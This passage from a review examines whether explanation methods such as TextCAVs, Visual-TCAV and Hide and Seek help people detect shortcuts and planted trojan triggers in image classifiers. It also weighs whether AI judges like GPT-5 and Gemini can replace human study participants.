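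Casper and colleagues conclude that, across the original study and the competition, several methods together helped people rediscover all eight patch and object triggers. This does not show that any single method worked for all eight. Style triggers remained hard to find.

A second contest tested the entrants themselves. The organisers had planted four more object triggers and kept them secret. Entrants could use any method to look for them and had one guess per trigger, with no answer options to choose from.

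| Entrant | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| Nguyen | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

The wrong guesses are in italics. The entrants got 15 of 20 right, even though the triggers were fairly weak. The chair, for example, made the network predict "coho salmon" only 18% of the time. However, they were specialists using tools that most of them had built or adapted, and they knew the network contained exactly four hidden objects. An engineer checking an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

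Nicolson's two results with TextCAVs show how much success depends on the user. The method came third of four when workers had to pick the trigger from its captions, a fixed list of five concepts per class. Nicolson, who could try a word, look at the result and try another, found every secret trigger with it.

### Testing a concept by typing it

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) removes much of the work that makes TCAV unsuitable for finding unexpected shortcuts by replacing TCAV's example pictures with words. It uses CLIP to turn a word or sentence *c* into a list of numbers *T*(*c*), and trains a linear map *A* to translate these into the activations of the model under test. The concept's direction is then *v* = *A*(*T*(*c*)).

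They worked at the last layer before the output, where the score for class *k* is a weighted sum of the activations. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is therefore the same for every image:

$$S_{c,k} = w_k \cdot v$$

Here *w*ₖ is the list of weights for class *k*. Once the translation is ready, testing another concept takes a single multiplication and no images, so a user can rank thousands of words. The trigger still has to be among those words, but a language model can write a long list of them. For the competition captions, Nicolson ranked concepts by how much more strongly they affected the trojan network than a clean one.

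The team also planted a shortcut in chest X-rays by removing from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung (atelectasis) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Every remaining patient with a collapsed lung therefore had a device. They trained one network on the reduced data and another on the full data, then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their effect on the "atelectasis" score.

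For the biased network, 44 of the top 50 sentences mentioned support devices, and only two related to the disease. The top five were all about tubes and other devices. For the standard network, 13 mentioned devices and 28 related to the disease. A radiologist would probably notice the problem from a difference this large.

The 13 sentences for the standard network show why a clean model is useful for comparison. Without one, a user would have to decide whether a count of 13 out of 50 indicates a shortcut, noise in the method or an ordinary association between sick patients and medical devices. Nicolson and colleagues could not tell which of several sources caused the unrelated sentences in their lists. They also read and labelled the sentences themselves, so the X-ray result is evidence about the explanation's content. No independent users have tested it.

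### What the successes have in common

People mostly found features with a clear location, such as the border around the edge, the snow behind the animal, and patches and objects with outlines. They consistently had trouble with features that lacked a clear location: the style triggers in this benchmark, colour and shape in the Two4Two concept display, and blur in the 2022 study by Adebayo's group. A hospital tag is therefore the easy kind of shortcut to find, while differences in scanner settings that affect the whole image are more like a style.

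Having a name for the feature also helped. Participants in the border test already had one, and the trojan survey listed eight candidates. The husky-and-wolf participants had neither a warning nor a list, so their result is the most encouraging for shortcuts that nobody suspects. But half of their photographs showed the classifier making a mistake, a clue that real users often lack.

Nicolson and Yun's team used a clean model for a similar purpose. It let them subtract what any network would have learned about the class and focus on the rest. The organisers could provide a clean model because they had planted the triggers in a standard network. With a natural shortcut, every available model may have learned the shortcut from the same data, so subtracting what the models have in common would remove the evidence.

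None of the successful tests required participants to decide whether the feature was a fault. That decision seemed to cause difficulty in the railway experiment, and a developer has to make it before fixing anything.

Newer work has moved towards other questions. In a second user study for *DEXTER*, 100 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether synthetic images matched what a classifier focused on, such as shape, texture or context. An image can match the classifier's focus without helping anyone discover a shortcut, so this study does not extend the trojan survey. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated that survey with new methods and human participants.

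A more promising approach is to create the revealing mistakes artificially. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes an interface that shows a person an image beside a counterfactual version of it. The person decides whether to discard the counterfactual or add it to the training data. For comparison, a "random teacher" makes the same decisions by coin toss, to test whether any improvement in the model comes from the person's judgement or just from the extra images.

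## Can automatic scores or AI judges replace the human participants?

Automatic scores and AI judges can filter out explanations that carry no information about a shortcut, but they can't yet show that people would find the shortcut. The newest planted-shortcut tests of this kind collected no human answers, so it is unclear whether people would do as well as the results suggest.

Researchers want substitutes mainly because human studies are expensive. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 on the Two4Two studies, including pilots and software licences, and a repeat would cost about half that. They needed more than ten pilot studies to settle the design. They also barred past participants from later rounds, so testing each new display requires new people.

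Some tests are much cheaper. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 for five to eight minutes and estimated that testing one more method in one scenario would cost about $50. But that price is for short tasks that anyone can do. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of explaining why a model recognised a bullmastiff. People who don't know dog breeds may give a high score to a map that highlights features common to all dogs.

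An automatic score or AI judge can support the claim that an explanation changes when the model relies on the shortcut, or the separate claim that a person who sees the explanation would understand that the model relies on it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls the first property faithfulness and the second usefulness, and warns that researchers often confuse them. A computer can test faithfulness without participants, but usefulness also depends on the reader.

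### The caption test with GPT-5 as the participant

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) repeated the caption experiment with an AI judge in a later revision of *Visual-TCAV*. They trained networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, using a tag (a letter in a coloured square) in place of the caption. One network saw no tags in training and another saw a tag on every picture. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures with the wrong tags, such as a cucumber with a "T" for taxi.

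TCAV counts how often a concept raises a class score, and Visual-TCAV estimates by how much. It first uses Integrated Gradients at an inner layer to credit each channel *i* at each position (*a*, *b*) with part of the score for class *k*. The attribution of concept *c* is then

$$A_{c,k} = \sum_{a,b} m_c(a,b) \sum_i p_{c,i}\, r_{k,i}(a,b)$$

where *r* is the credit, *p* is how closely the channel matches the concept, and *m* is a map, from 0 to 1, of where the network recognises the concept. Users see this map, the attribution for each class and some example pictures of the concept.

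Ordinary TCAV did badly on these networks. When the training pictures had tags, it gave high scores to both the object and the tag, even for networks that were easily fooled by wrong tags. TCAV scores had followed the ground truth closely in the original caption experiment, but that success evidently doesn't carry over to every network.

For the AI judge, GPT-5, the researchers used three methods to explain both networks' decisions on 60 pictures, half of cucumbers and half of taxis. GPT-5 saw each picture with its explanation and had to choose whether the object or the tag seemed more responsible for the decision. It could also answer that it couldn't tell, which counted as wrong.

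| Explanation | Cucumbers | Taxis | Overall | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 96.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.0% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 80.0% | 65.8% | 0% |

De Santis and colleagues did not ask people the same questions. They point out that Kim and colleagues' human experiment also found attribution maps misleading, but the two experiments used different networks, pictures and questions. There is no human result to compare with for the concept explanation, because Kim and colleagues never showed TCAV scores to their workers.

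The task was also easier for GPT-5 with Visual-TCAV because the display includes a number for each concept. GPT-5 could answer by picking the larger number, so the 98.3% result mainly confirms that the larger number usually belonged to the right feature, which a short program could have checked. People could probably compare two numbers too, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would understand or believe them.

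The figure for Grad-CAM depends partly on how declined questions are scored. GPT-5 declined to answer 18 of the 120 questions and got 84% of the others right. If it had guessed on those 18, its expected score would have been about 79%.

The researchers left zebras out because only the other two classes had a clear right answer. The network trained with tags on every picture had learned to ignore the "Z" and label a picture "zebra" if the picture had neither a "C" nor a "T", so a judge who has to choose between "zebra" and "Z" cannot give the correct answer. Real shortcuts can also work like this, and a test with two fixed options will miss them.

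### Attribution that should fall as the shortcut takes over

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, tested faithfulness without any judge. Their method takes a concept in words, such as "smiling", and uses a model that links images and text to find the 50 pictures that match it best. It then hides the part of each picture that shows the concept and records how the classifier's output changes:

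$$\text{Attr}(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[M(x_i) - M(\tilde{x}_i)\big]$$

Here *M* is the probability the classifier gives to the class, *x*ᵢ is a picture, *x̃*ᵢ is the same picture with the concept hidden, and *K* is 50. If hiding a smile lowers the probability of "male" from 0.9 to 0.7, that picture contributes 0.2. The final score is the average divided by the standard deviation across pictures, so concepts with erratic results score lower.

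In their main evaluation, Tokas and colleagues also made the answer key by hiding concepts, which could favour their own method. They added the shortcut test to answer this objection. They put a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, in a fixed position on some of the training pictures. They trained a classifier for each share of pictures with the block, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. As the share grows, the classifier can rely more on the block and less on the real content, so the average attribution to real concepts should fall.

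The test used 26 concepts for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and 103 for COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. The table shows how closely average attribution followed the decline in the classifier's use of real content, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model, ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
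| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model, CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model, SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

The paper is inconsistent about what it correlated. According to the text, it used accuracy on pictures without blocks at four shares, but according to the table's caption, it used the gap between accuracy without and with blocks at eleven shares. The reported p-values are consistent with eleven shares. Both measures fall as the classifier depends more on the block, so a positive correlation is the right result in either case.

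Hide and Seek was the only method with a clear positive correlation on both datasets, which is good evidence that its scores respond to the shortcut. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. Average attribution could fall by half or by a hundredth and the correlation could still be 0.85, though a person would hardly notice the smaller fall.

The block was also not on the list of concepts, so the scores could show that real features mattered less but not what had replaced them. Even that drop would be hard to see without a clean model for comparison. Tokas and colleagues advise users to compare the ranking of concepts rather than interpret individual values, but the test measured the size of the values. A user who followed the advice could see "smiling" ranked first for both a sound classifier and one that depended on the block.

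### Letting an AI decide what is spurious

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, by Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), used Gemini 3 Pro for a different purpose. Their method erases concepts from a network's internal representation to find two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction when all others are erased, and a contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction.

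To estimate how often the networks relied on spurious concepts, the researchers gave Gemini the class name and a list of words and asked it to label each word relevant or irrelevant. Gemini saw no pictures or explanations. The researchers then used its labels to classify explanations as plausible, partly plausible or implausible, and did not report having people check the labels.

The instructions define a concept as relevant if its presence provides useful information about the class. Many shortcuts fit that definition because they predict the label. One example in the prompt gives "wet" as relevant to "ship", but the paper uses water in pictures of ships as an example of a spurious feature. A judge that follows the prompt could therefore approve the paper's own example of a shortcut.

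Gemini's labels also can't show whether the network used a concept. Canizales and colleagues edited pictures to remove concepts that were necessary according to their explanations, such as the sea and freight around ships. The networks still classified 96% of the edited pictures correctly. The researchers found that the concepts remained in the internal representation and suggest that the networks had inferred them from context. That may be right, but someone who read "sea" in the explanation would still expect the network to fail without the sea.

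In Enouen and Galhotra's debugging study, GPT-3.5 picked suspect concepts about as usefully as students did, so an AI can be good at this kind of sorting. But neither the students nor Gemini had to decide for themselves whether relying on an irrelevant feature was a fault.

### Do the scores predict what helps people?

Older automatic scores were poor substitutes for human participants in one study. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 laypeople decide whether a classifier's labels were correct, with or without explanations. They compared people's accuracy with three common scores for attribution maps. All three measure how well a map matches a box people drew around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday objects. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for a second map method on both datasets, correlations were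 between −0.12 and 0.07.

These scores are especially unsuitable for finding shortcuts. If a classifier relies on the background, an accurate map highlights the area outside the box and gets a low score. The scores also apply only to maps, so none of the three could have predicted Nguyen and colleagues' finding that, on everyday objects, three similar training pictures helped people more than Grad-CAM did (76.1% correct against 72.6%).

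Faithfulness scores measure how far the class score drops when the pixels that a map marks as important are removed. Colin and colleagues found that none of these scores predicted which maps would help people. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that on the husky-and-wolf task, more faithful maps even tended to be less useful. With only six attribution methods to compare, this could be chance, but it gives no support for choosing a method by its faithfulness score.

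Simulated users come closer to the human task. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to do the participants' tasks and compared the results with human studies, two of them new, with 20 people per type of explanation. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that large differences between explanations in the human results also appeared in the simulations. It still advises against replacing people, because cognitive biases affect human decisions. A trained algorithm can also use patterns that people don't see, as the classifier behind the Explainer Divergence Score did.

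Language models need no such training and can read the same display as a participant. *ConSim* (2025) used them to compare concept explanations of text classifiers, but described the results as an approximation that could justify a later human study. It cited earlier work by De Bona and colleagues in which AI and human conclusions tended to agree, though *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this evidence came from a single study with four conditions.

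*Beyond Proxy Metrics* is a much broader comparison, covering 14 models that can read images and five human studies of explanations. It concentrates on whether AI judges put explanations in the same order as people do, which is what someone choosing between methods needs to know. Exact agreement isn't necessary for this. If people average *h*_A with explanation A and *h*_B with B, and the judge's scores are off by *e*_A and *e*_B, the order is safe as long as

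$$|e_A - e_B| < |h_A - h_B|$$

In the Two4Two study, people scored about 49 points higher with the example grid than with concepts, so a judge could greatly overestimate how well people do with concepts and still rank the grid higher. Counterfactuals beat the grid by only 3.7 points, so a judge that overestimated the grid by 5 points and scored counterfactuals correctly would reverse their order.

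An AI judge's errors will often differ between displays, because it may read printed numbers almost perfectly but misread a faint heat map. If a study has been published, its results may also be in the model's training data, and the model could then repeat the human ranking without working it out from the displays.

AI participants have also failed to match people on other tasks. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 people. This is only weak evidence about a judge such as GPT-5, because GPT-4o is well behind current models and the task involved no explanations.

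### What a substitute can rule out

If a method gives the same output whether or not a model relies on the shortcut, nobody can detect the shortcut from that output, so researchers can rule out the method for this task without recruiting anyone. A difference in output doesn't prove that people can detect the shortcut, because the difference may be too small or too obscure for them to see.

An AI judge can roughly check how readable a display is. If a capable model is given the two candidate features and still can't identify from the display which one matters, a hurried crowdworker will probably struggle too. But people may recognise things the judge misses, as they did when they beat CLIP at identifying trojan triggers, so it makes more sense to use the judge in pilot studies, to find confusing displays before paying participants, than to use it to reject methods.

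Human tests are still necessary to find out how people misread an explanation. For example, the background changed only slightly in the Two4Two counterfactuals, so a score based on the size of the change would not have predicted that participants would wrongly think the model relied on it.

Only tests with people can show whether an unwarned user would become suspicious and reject the vision model. GPT-5's prompt named both candidate features, and Gemini's included instructions to look for irrelevant concepts. Researchers could remove these hints, but they would still need human participants to find out whether engineers flag problems as readily as an AI does.
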